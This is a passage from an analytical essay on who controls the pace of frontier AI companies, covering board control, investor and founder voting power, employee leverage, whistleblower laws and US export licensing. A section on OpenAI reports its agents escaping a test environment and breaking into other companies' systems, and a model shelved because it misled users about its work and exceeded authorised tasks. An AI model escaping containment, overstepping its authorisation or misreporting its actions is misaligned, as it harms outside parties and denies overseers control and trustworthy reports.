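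None of these experiments or field studies measured strategic delegation among AI companies. An overconfident chief executive at an AI lab would not be evidence of it either, since such people can end up in charge for other reasons. Many founders are overconfident before any investor chooses them. Englmaier cites a 1988 survey of 2,994 entrepreneurs, a third of whom were certain that their business would survive, although three quarters of new ventures failed within five years. *Confidence and Organizations* (Espitia, 2026) shows that even an organisation with no rival might hire someone with too much faith in his own information, because an employee with better judgement would respond too little to news. To show strategic delegation at an AI company, a researcher would need evidence that the owners chose a manager whose goals or beliefs differed from their own because of how they expected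 a rival to respond.

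## Who controls the pace at an AI company: executives, boards or investors?

Investors can choose an aggressive or a cautious chief executive only if they control the appointment, and at OpenAI and Anthropic they do not. At both companies, people whom the investors did not choose appoint most of the directors, so that somebody can put safety ahead of profit. This power may not be enough to slow the company down.

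### Agency costs with two principals

In *Theory of the Firm* (1976), the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling studied what it costs an owner to have someone else run her company. A manager who owns the whole company pays the full price of a lavish office. If he sells 90 per cent of the shares, he bears only a tenth of the price but still enjoys the whole office. Jensen and Meckling defined agency costs as the sum of what the owner spends watching the manager, what the manager spends reassuring her, and the loss that remains because he still doesn't do exactly what she wants.

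In the example race, an owner with a loss value (L) of 90 loses 13 points if her manager goes Fast against a Careful rival. If she can prevent this by paying an inspector 4 points, her agency costs fall from 13 to 4. If an inspector would cost more than 13, she is better off accepting the manager's choice.

This calculation works because only the owner's loss counts. A company with both investors and a public mission has two principals. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) uses the term "mission guardians" for directors or trustees who can override investors to protect the company's stated purpose. For example, the investors might have an L of 20 and the guardians an L of 90.

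| | Investors (L = 20) | Guardians (L = 90) |
|---|---|---|
| Rival is Careful | Want Fast; lose 8 if the company is Careful | Want Careful; lose 13 if the company is Fast |
| Rival is Fast | Want Fast; lose 15.2 if the company is Careful | Want Careful; lose 1.6 if the company is Fast |

Whatever the chief executive does, either the investors or the guardians bear an agency cost. Closer supervision cannot remove it, because making him obey the guardians leaves the investors worse off. He also has more freedom than a manager with one boss, because he can tell the investors that the guardians insist on a delay and tell the guardians that the investors won't pay for one.

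Investors lose the most from caution when the rival is Fast, and the guardians gain very little by insisting on it. Guardians are therefore likely to meet the strongest resistance in a close race.

### OpenAI's crisis of November 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations. It needed more capital, so it set up for-profit subsidiaries that sold equity to investors and gave some to employees. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, investors agreed to cap their profits at up to 100 times what they put in, and OpenAI advised them to think of their investment in the spirit of a donation.

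The nonprofit's board remained in charge of everything. Its directors chose their own successors and owed their legal duties to the nonprofit's purposes. Usually, only a nonprofit's directors and the state attorney general can sue to enforce these duties. Microsoft had invested $13 billion but had no vote on the board.

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The board had the legal right to do this, and neither Microsoft nor the employees had legal power to stop it. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later said the aim was to strengthen OpenAI and make it better able to achieve its mission.

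OpenAI's board had formal control, the legal right to make the decision, but Microsoft and OpenAI's employees had bargaining power, the ability to make that decision damaging for the board. Microsoft hired Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to rebuild OpenAI inside Microsoft, as McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024) recount in *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*. About 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to follow them. Within days the board took Altman back, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left.

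The example race suggests why even very cautious directors might give in. Suppose their L is 90 and every other lab goes Fast. If they hold out and the staff leave, some other lab wins, with a 20 per cent chance of a disaster, an outcome worth 0.8 × 90 = 72 to them. If they give in, their own lab goes Fast but still wins half the time, which is worth 76. Giving in is better for any L below 100, so the threat can work even on directors who don't care about money. It would fail against directors who thought their own lab, under that chief executive, was more dangerous than its rivals.

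The crisis is good evidence about who could remove OpenAI's chief executive but weaker evidence about who set the company's speed, because the board publicly complained about his honesty rather than a particular model or release. Fried and Reiter say only that the board acted "apparently in part for safety-related reasons". Still, a board that cannot enforce a dismissal will struggle to impose a delay that the chief executive and most of the staff oppose. A rival that had read OpenAI's legal documents in October 2023 and modelled the company on its directors' preferences would have misjudged who controlled it.

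### The 2025 restructuring and the Musk trial

In 2025, OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all of the corporation's directors and can veto major transactions. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also block any corporate action related to safety and security. According to Fried and Reiter, the corporation's directors must ignore investors' interests on safety and security matters.

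Formally, this gives the guardians direct control over the pace, since the committee could stop a release. But the Foundation has put all but one of its directors on the corporation's board, so most of them will already have taken part in any board decision to approve a release. The veto is therefore a less independent check than it appears.

The restructuring also left the sources of bargaining power in place. Employees can still leave for a rival, and the company still needs enormous amounts of capital. Fried and Reiter conclude that the restructuring does little to reduce the risk of another crisis like the one in 2023.

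In 2024 Elon Musk sued Altman, Brockman and OpenAI for breach of charitable trust, trying to hold the company to its original purpose. He had helped found it and had put in $38 million. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, reports that he wanted $150 billion redirected to a charitable trust, the for-profit structure unwound and Altman removed from the board.

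On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland, a jury took two hours to find that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing. The jury's role was advisory, but the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, adopted its finding and dismissed the claims. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

The court therefore did not decide whether Altman's and Brockman's early messages to Musk had created a charitable trust, or whether the later restructuring had breached it. A ruling for Musk could have limited what OpenAI's current directors may do, regardless of what they and the investors agreed. Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, does not let donors sue over a charity's fiduciary duties, so without such a ruling, enforcement is left mainly to the directors and the attorney general.

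The trial also showed how much money OpenAI's leaders have at stake. Brockman disclosed that his share of the company was worth about $30 billion, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

### Anthropic's trust, founders and shareholders

OpenAI was moving towards a stock market listing at the time of the trial, but Anthropic listed first. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after an offering that raised $81.3 billion, the largest on record. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of shares with different voting rights.

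| Holder | What the holder can vote on |
|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust (one Class T share) | Elects and removes four of the seven directors |
| The seven co-founders jointly (one Class F share) | 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the other three directors |
| Public shareholders and others with Class A shares | The remaining 49.9% |
| Employees other than the founders (Class E) | Certain limited matters |
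| Business partners such as Amazon and Google (Class N) | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote |

Anthropic's mission guardian is its trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that four of the five seats were filled in October 2026. The trustees were the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

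The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, or set the company's strategy; it can only choose directors who might. A vacancy can also remove its majority on the board. In October 2026, before the listing, loops (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, pointed out in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that one of the trust's four board seats was vacant. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, including Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president. The chief executive had the right to break ties, so Amodei would have won if the board had split along those lines.

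Investors have also had a "kill switch", which Fried and Reiter describe as letting a supermajority of stockholders end the trust and remove the directors it appointed. loops found no such power in the company's certificate of incorporation and inferred that it was in the trust agreement, which is not public.

The listing seems to have changed who can control Anthropic's pace. Fried and Reiter analysed the company before its founders received 50.1 per cent of the general vote. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. If he is right, guardians who want to slow the company down need to worry less about investors and more about the founders and employees, whose work they would be slowing.

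Anthropic's investors agreed to have little say in how the company is run. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reports that the company asked existing shareholders to approve special voting rights for the founders. The S-1 warns buyers of Class A shares that they generally cannot affect the outcome of any vote. Investors who badly want to own part of a company have little power to bargain over how it is run, and such terms have become common. According to Lichtenberg, 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock.

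The founders are not a single player either. Each has one vote on how to use their joint share, so Amodei needs at least three of the other six to agree with him. If there is no majority, the share generally follows the way Class A shareholders split. The public can therefore decide the matter when the founders are divided, though it cannot outvote them when they are united. The founders lose their special share some time after fewer than three of them remain in the group that holds it. According to Libnanews, in *Anthropic*, the trust would then keep its board seats and Class A shareholders would elect the other directors.

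Contracts also limit the pace, even if the suppliers never vote. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, with about $70 billion due within 12 months. Anthropic had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before the offering, which is enough to pay those bills during a one-year pause. It would need much more revenue or new capital to pay the rest. These commitments will put pressure on any future board to keep releasing products.

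### Companies with a controlling founder

Altman testified at the Musk trial that OpenAI's founders "didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person". At some of its competitors, one person has far more control than any executive at OpenAI or Anthropic does.

| Company | Who can elect most of the directors | Chief executive |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation | Sam Altman |
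| Anthropic | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Dario Amodei |
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, if they vote together | Sundar Pichai |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | Mark Zuckerberg |
| xAI, as part of SpaceX | Elon Musk | Elon Musk |

Meta and xAI fit the unitary assumption best. Zuckerberg and Musk do not need the investors' consent, and a director who opposes them can expect to lose her seat. A modeller can reasonably use the founder's own loss value for the whole company, as in the dominant-leader defence of the assumption. At Alphabet, overruling the board would require two people to agree, and someone else, whose aims may differ from theirs, runs the company for them.

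A founder with formal control still depends on other people. Zuckerberg needs scarce researchers, and they can leave Meta as easily as OpenAI's staff could have left OpenAI during their dispute with its board.

Knowing who decides also doesn't tell us what that person wants. Musk told the court that he was defending a charity dedicated to the good of humanity. OpenAI replied that he was trying to hold back a competitor of xAI. An analyst who accepted Musk's account might give him a high L, because a safe win by someone else would still serve humanity, while one who accepted OpenAI's would give him a low L. Nobody doubts that Musk is in charge of xAI, but these two values could put it in different games.

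A founder with a low L is also more dangerous than a director with the same L, because a majority of the board can outvote the director.

### Do guardians do too little?

In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017), Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales gave one reason to expect a company to abandon its social aims, a process they call amoral drift. Suppose a shareholder would pay $1,000 to keep her company from doing some harm, and a bidder who plans to do it offers her $10 more than her shares are worth. She would refuse if her decision settled the matter, but if there is only a one in a thousand chance that it does, she counts the harm as only $1 and sells.

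When enough shareholders reason like this, the bidder wins, even if most would have preferred that he lose. Directors who want to keep control therefore adopt the harmful but profitable policy before any bidder appears. Many directors also believe they have a legal duty to maximise shareholder value, so drift can happen without a bidder.

The remedies Hart and Zingales discuss take power away from shareholders. A founder can write the social aim into the company's charter, give some shares more votes than others, or entrench a board like that of a charitable foundation. Anthropic's current structure blocks a hostile takeover because nobody can buy enough Class A shares to outvote the founders or the trust.

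*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that this is not enough for AI companies. They need scarce researchers and huge amounts of computing power, and they have given both employees and suppliers large stakes in future profits. The chapter calls these employees and suppliers "superstakeholders". They can push a company towards profit without voting, as Microsoft and the employees did at OpenAI.

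Anthropic has superstakeholders too. At the offering price of $83, Amazon and Google each held shares worth more than $100 billion, and each founder held roughly 240 million shares, worth about $20 billion. The founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, which weakens their own profit motive but not that of employees and partners.

The law may also make it safer for trustees to intervene too little than too much. According to Anthropic's lawyers, the company and groups of long-standing stockholders can sue the trustees. The *Harvard Law Review* chapter observes that stockholders might well sue trustees who harm the company but presumably not those who let it do something unsafe and profitable.

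### Can guardians do too much?

Fried and Reiter accept that guardians may be too passive, but argue that they may also act so forcefully that they harm both their own mission and the investors. Their main example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, Unilever agreed to independent directors who chose their own successors and could override it to protect the brand's social mission. In July 2021, the directors announced that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract, because they thought selling there was inconsistent with the mission.

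Counter-boycotts and lawsuits followed, and several American states sold their investments in Unilever. The directors' attempt to end sales of Ben & Jerry's in Israel led Unilever to override them in 2022 and give the licensee what it needed to continue those sales permanently.

Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI. The board nearly wiped out the investors' stakes, lost its seats, and may have made the company less safe, since some of the researchers most concerned about safety later left. They think a kill switch reduces this danger, because guardians who know that investors can remove them will be more restrained.

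Fried and Reiter's account of OpenAI depends on what would have happened if the board had not dismissed Sam Altman. McDonnell and Rozenshtein wrote in 2024 that OpenAI had come to look like an ordinary technology company, and that many insiders thought it was neglecting safety. If the dismissal caused this, Fried and Reiter are right that the guardians defeated their own purpose. But if OpenAI was already drifting, as the *Harvard Law Review* chapter suggests, the crisis may mainly have revealed that the board had lost control.

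Two failures are also a small sample. Foundations control many companies in Denmark, and McDonnell and Rozenshtein report that studies generally find these companies as profitable as comparable ones. Evidence on the social effects of foundation control is scarcer but also favourable. These results are only mildly reassuring about AI companies, because few Danish firms could lose nearly all their staff to a competitor within a week.

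The two theories can be reconciled. Guardians with formal control but little bargaining power can give way, which looks like drift, or fight and lose, which is what Fried and Reiter warn about. In both cases, a kill switch makes the guardians more likely to give way without making them stronger.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities. The company had previously pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The trust already had the right to elect a majority of the board, so it could in principle have defended the old pledge.

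Amoral drift is one explanation. A pause would have cost employees, investors and suppliers a great deal of money, and the guardians let the company remove the obligation. Fried and Reiter's theory also fits. Suppose that the investors would lose 10 points in the example race by removing the guardians. If the rival is Careful, the guardians can insist on Careful too, because the investors lose only 8 points by accepting. If the rival is Fast, the investors would lose 15.2 points by accepting, so they would remove the guardians instead. Guardians who foresee this insist on Careful only when the rival is Careful.

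A single player with an L of 60 would do the same even if no one's power or goals had changed. It could have made the original pledge hoping other companies would follow, then dropped it when they did not.

Bargaining between guardians and investors could also produce this policy. With loss values of 90 and 20, a compromise weighted by influence matches the rival if the guardians have between about 38 and 90 per cent of the influence. The new policy is therefore compatible with guardians who are fairly weak or who dominate the company. The bargaining explanation fails the test applied to bureaucratic explanations, because a company with one consistent goal would have made the same decision.

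A better test would come if Anthropic had a clear lead and found its safeguards inadequate. A single player with an L of 60 would then have good reason to pause, while a company that had come to care more about profit would look for a reason to continue. Minutes showing whether the trust's directors had opposed the February change or asked for it would also help.

On the day of the listing, Amodei made a new promise that Anthropic would pace the training and deployment of its systems, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that they were safe, and would not bend to business pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Three weeks earlier, Mowshowitz had read the S-1 to mean that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company but would otherwise slow down only if the whole industry did.

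Public shareholders don't have enough votes to hold Amodei to his promise. If the trust's four seats are filled, its directors could dismiss him for breaking that promise, but they would first have to consider how many staff would leave with him.

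## Can employees and safety teams slow a company down?

Staff at AI companies have bargaining power because they have scarce skills, know about dangers that outsiders can't see, and can embarrass their employer in public. Some also run the safety tests that leaders rely on when deciding whether to release a model. Employees have used this power to stop a contract and to win more freedom to criticise their employers. There is much less evidence that they have slowed a frontier lab whose leaders wanted to go faster.

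In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people who are unhappy with an organisation, such as its employees, can leave it, which he called exit, or stay and try to change it, which he called voice. The threat of exit strengthens voice, because managers listen to people they need to keep. But actual exit can weaken voice. Hirschman had noticed that Nigeria's railways stayed bad even though shippers could use lorries instead. The customers who switched were the ones who would have complained loudest.

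### When a threat to leave works

Suppose a lab's chief executive has a loss value (L) of 20 in the example race, and her best researchers threaten to leave unless the lab is Careful. Without them, the lab could still go Fast but would be less likely to win. When the rival is Careful, the threat works if losing them would cut the lab's chance of winning from 80 per cent to below 67. When the rival is Fast, losing them would have to cut it from 50 per cent to about 26. Staff therefore have less power over a lab's speed when its rival is Fast.

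Safety researchers have less leverage over a lab than the people who train its models, because losing safety researchers may make the lab more dangerous without slowing it down.

Staff may also use their power against caution. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) reports that when nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened in a November 2023 letter to move to Microsoft, they also rejected the argument that the company was moving too fast to be safe.

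Equity is one reason employees might favour speed. Suppose an employee with an L of 60, who wants her lab to match its rival, is given shares that add 40 points to the value of a win and are worthless otherwise. A win is now worth 140 to her and a safe loss is still worth 60, so her L falls to about 43 on the usual scale. She now wants to go Fast whatever the rival does, although she likes the rival as much as before and is just as afraid of a disaster. Shares that added 29 points would have been enough to change her preference.

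Equity can also discourage employees from criticizing their company. In 2024, the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. OpenAI backed down after press coverage (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*).

### The most cautious may leave first

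Suppose five senior researchers with loss values of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 90 decide a lab's speed by majority vote. The middle value is 60, so the lab matches its rival. If the two most cautious researchers resign in protest against going Fast, the middle value falls to 40 and the lab always goes Fast.

Something like this may have happened at OpenAI. Jan Leike, who helped lead its Superalignment team, left in 2024 and went to Anthropic, saying safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati eventually left too. Fried and Reiter list both among the researchers reported to be the most safety-oriented.

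But OpenAI still had worried people after these departures. In September 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who has absorbed how serious the stakes are, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). The example of the five researchers also leaves out the possibility that the people who remain may become more cautious as they learn more.

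### A faction that leaves can become a rival

Race models usually fix the number of players in advance, so they cannot show a faction leaving one lab and founding another. Anthropic began this way in 2021, when a group of OpenAI employees left and promised to focus more on safety. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, started xAI in 2023. After leaving OpenAI, Ilya Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024, and Mira Murati founded Thinking Machines, where John Schulman, another OpenAI co-founder, is now chief scientist.

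A cautious faction that leaves to start its own lab can add to a race, even if its members are sincere. If people with an L of 60 leave a lab whose leaders have an L of 20, their new lab will go Fast, because their best reply is to match their former employer. If they have an L of 90, their lab will stay Careful but win only one time in five, which will make it hard to attract investors. The split also adds a competitor. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, when enmity is 0.8 and no team's capability is known, going from two teams to three raises the chance of disaster from 37.5 to 58 per cent. To offset this increase, the split would have to reduce the enmity of all three teams to about 0.53.

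Anthropic has acted partly as a cautious lab and partly as a competitor in the AI race. Fortune (2026) reported that it refused Pentagon contract terms that OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon accepted, and that the Pentagon told the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development. At the same time, Anthropic disclosed that its own model was writing more than 80 per cent of its code.

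Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training research at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports his view that Anthropic's staff understand the risks but are "locked in a race to get there first", because they believe no rival would act as responsibly. A lab that matches its rivals would reason this way, although the belief that it is the safest lab would justify racing even more strongly.

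It is harder to say whether the field would be safer if Anthropic's founders had stayed at OpenAI. They might have won some arguments there, and the staff might have been less united behind Sam Altman in November 2023. They might also have lost every argument and had no company of their own where they could try a different approach.

Anthropic also gives cautious people at other labs somewhere to go, which makes their threats to leave more credible but also makes them more likely to leave instead of staying to argue. Safe Superintelligence said at its founding that it would not sell anything until it had built a safe superintelligence. That spares it the pressure to release products, but it still competes with other labs to hire researchers and build superintelligence.

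### Protests and resignations

Employees have had most success when they asked for something specific that their employer could afford to give.

| Case | Demand | Leverage | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, Google, 2018 | End a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage | About 4,000 signatures and several resignations | Google abandoned the project |
| Departures from OpenAI's safety teams, 2024 | More priority for safety, and freedom to criticise | Resignations and press coverage | OpenAI gave way on Kokotajlo's equity but kept developing more powerful models |
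| Pentagon deal, Google, 2026 | Refuse classified military work | More than 600 signatures, a resignation and a union vote | Google went ahead |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | US support for international tools to control the pace | More than 1,100 signatures, including executives' | OpenAI and Anthropic supported it; President Trump rejected a slowdown |
| Coxon's resignation, September 2026 | An end to the race for self-improving superintelligence | Publicity and support from two team leaders at Anthropic | Altman and Dario Amodei called for a slower pace that month |

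The two Google cases show how the same kind of protest can become less effective. International Business Times UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* gives the figures for Project Maven and reports that some 20 directors and vice presidents openly signed the 2026 letter. But by 2026, most of Google's competitors had signed similar deals, so its unhappy staff had fewer other places to work. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic had also shown that refusing could hurt a company. These differences probably mattered more than the smaller number of signatures.

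Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, describes in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) how he organised a petition asking Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, to fight the company's deal with the Pentagon. More than 250 employees signed it. Turner thought Google valued Dean enough that he could stop the deal, or force restrictions on it, by threatening to leave. Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, but Google made the deal and Turner resigned. Dean later left too, but by then he could no longer prevent the deal, and Turner acknowledges in an update that no public information connects Dean's departure with the Pentagon.

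DeepMind workers also tried to gain more influence without leaving. In May 2026, 98 per cent of the Communication Workers Union members at DeepMind who voted backed a bid to unionise, in part to end military use of Google's AI. A union can make it safer to object, because several hundred workers who refuse a task are harder to replace than one.

The 2024 departures from OpenAI did more to secure freedom of speech than to make the company more cautious. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published a letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six stayed anonymous, according to The Hill. The signatories asked companies not to enforce agreements that prevented criticism about risks and to support a culture of open criticism, both of which a company could do without delaying a model.

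Company leaders supported *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) alongside staff, so it was not a revolt against management. The statement lists 1,171 employees as signatories, including Amodei, four other Anthropic co-founders and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape its wording. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI research, but they do not ask any company to slow down alone. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that the signatories disagree with each other. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks that deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

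Such a letter could slow a race between labs with an L of 60 by changing what they expect of each other. Schulman wrote that he signed partly because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. But every lab in the example race does better when its rival is Careful, even if it plans to go Fast itself, so executives would have reason to sign regardless of what they intended to do. A rival would learn less from a signature than from a step that burdens the company, such as letting in outside evaluators.

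Resigning is a greater sacrifice, so it is better evidence of what people believe. But people who resign don't always make a demand. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, left in February 2026, warning that the "world is in peril" and planning to study poetry. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, according to Global News, but he also said he was proud of his work there.

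Coxon's resignation was unusual because two people who stayed at Anthropic publicly supported him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10 per cent and said that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." If he is right, Anthropic's executives are more worried than its junior staff. They may agree with the company's critics about the danger but disagree about what rivals would do if Anthropic slowed down.

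Altman and Amodei called for a slower pace after Coxon resigned, but the timing is weak evidence that he influenced them. Both had supported some form of pacing in July, and that summer's security incidents had given them other reasons to return to the subject.

### Who stopped OpenAI's models?

OpenAI did slow some of its work in 2026. In July, its agents escaped from a test environment and broke into other companies' systems. Altman said the incident had forced the company to pause training. Nolan writes that OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training, partly in response to growing concern, including the July letter. But OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had started training a model much more powerful than GPT-6 Astra, its most capable released model. In September, after further incidents, it said it would temporarily stop training its top models on tasks that involve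 external tools.

Later that month, OpenAI abandoned the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was more likely than its predecessor to mislead users about what it had done and to go beyond the task they had authorised. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points (Rai 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* calls the decision a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds.

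Jain explained the decision, but this doesn't show that Jain's team made it. OpenAI's leaders had their own reasons to hold the model back. The company was preparing to list its shares, its models had caused several embarrassing incidents, and an assistant that misreports its own work is of little use to customers. Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης λόγω ανησυχιών*, a Greek account of the Wall Street Journal's report, quotes a spokesperson as saying that people want to know AI is being developed safely and that this starts with what companies do. The spokesperson also promised to work with Florida and other states on rules for the whole industry.

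The delay was also a smaller commercial setback than it might seem. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* reports that OpenAI had added two other models to its GPT-6 range the week before, and that a spokesperson said more would follow soon. A single player that cared only about long-run profit might have made the same choice. Better evidence of the safety team's power would be a record showing that it opposed the release while commercial executives wanted to go ahead.

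Safety staff can slow a company without formal authority if their tests change its leaders' minds. Suppose a chief executive with an L of 20 believes that winning by going Fast carries a 20 per cent risk of disaster, and tests then show that the risk is higher for her own lab. She slows down once the figure passes 30 per cent if her rival is Careful, but only once it passes about 50 per cent if her rival is Fast. So even an honest and trusted safety team may fail to stop a lab that believes it is in a close race.

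The people who design the tests also influence how much caution a release requires. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its authorised limits and stopping it from giving up too easily. GPT-6.1 Astra had become less likely to give up too easily, so a company with a different standard could have called it progress.

Objecting can be risky for employees. According to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said her dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Whatever the reason for her dismissal, it may discourage other employees from objecting.

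### Legal protection for people who speak

Whistleblower laws forbid employers to punish employees who raise concerns, so they could keep some cautious people inside a company who would otherwise leave. But ordinary whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report that their employer has broken the law, so they did little to help the people who wrote the 2024 letter, who feared dangers that were not yet illegal.

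California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects certain employees of frontier developers who report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. They can report it to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to address it. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

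The law's main weakness is that it protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A researcher who trains models, as Coxon did, might see a danger first and still not be covered. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

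The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would cover more people. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report security vulnerabilities, violations of federal law, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger. Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). In Utah, a bill that would have given whistleblowers a right to sue passed a House committee without dissent, then died in the Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

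Whistleblower protection helps most when an outside authority can act on what employees report. If a researcher tells the attorney general that her lab is about to train a dangerous system, SB 53 may save her job, but it does not give her or her colleagues the power to stop the training.

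## How do rival agencies and branches make United States AI policy?

Several US government bodies share the power to stop a shipment of chips or take an AI model off the market, and they have different goals. The central one for exports is the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes the rules on selling sensitive technology abroad and issues the licences.

| Body | Mission in AI policy | Outside constituency |
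|---|---|---|
| White House | Sets priorities and settles disputes between agencies | Voters, donors, and executives who can reach the president |
| Commerce, including BIS | Promotes American business and controls exports | Chip makers and other exporters |
| Treasury | Protects the financial system and takes part in trade talks with China | Banks, investors and operators of critical infrastructure |
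| State | Conducts foreign policy | Allied governments |
| Defense | Buys military AI and judges the military risk of exports | Military contractors |
| Energy | Looks after nuclear weapons and the national laboratories | Scientists, laboratory contractors and power companies |
| Congress | Makes laws, sets budgets and investigates agencies | Local voters, employers and lobby groups |
| Courts | Decide whether officials have obeyed the law | None, though they hear only the disputes that people bring |
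| States | Pass their own safety and consumer laws | Residents and local companies |

A department's influence also depends on who runs it. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gained influence in June 2026, as David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, two advisers from Silicon Valley, were giving up their central roles. Amazon took its worries about the safety of Anthropic's models to Bessent, even though he did not oversee AI testing. The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross was not acting urgently enough.

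### How a chip licence gets approved

Executive Order 12981, which President Clinton issued in 1995, sets out how agencies review export licence applications. BIS sends each application to State, Defense and Energy, which have 30 days to recommend approval or denial. An agency that misses the deadline counts as having no objection. If the agencies disagree, a Commerce official who chairs an interagency committee decides. An agency that disagrees with the decision can appeal to a committee of assistant secretaries, then to a board of cabinet secretaries, and finally to the president.

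The president can also change licensing decisions before anyone applies, by changing the standard officials use. Until January 2026, officials by default refused to license powerful AI chips for China. BIS then began to consider Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), exports to China and Macau could not exceed half the quantity the seller shipped to American customers. A third party in the United States had to test the chips, and the government charged a 25 per cent tariff when they passed through the country.

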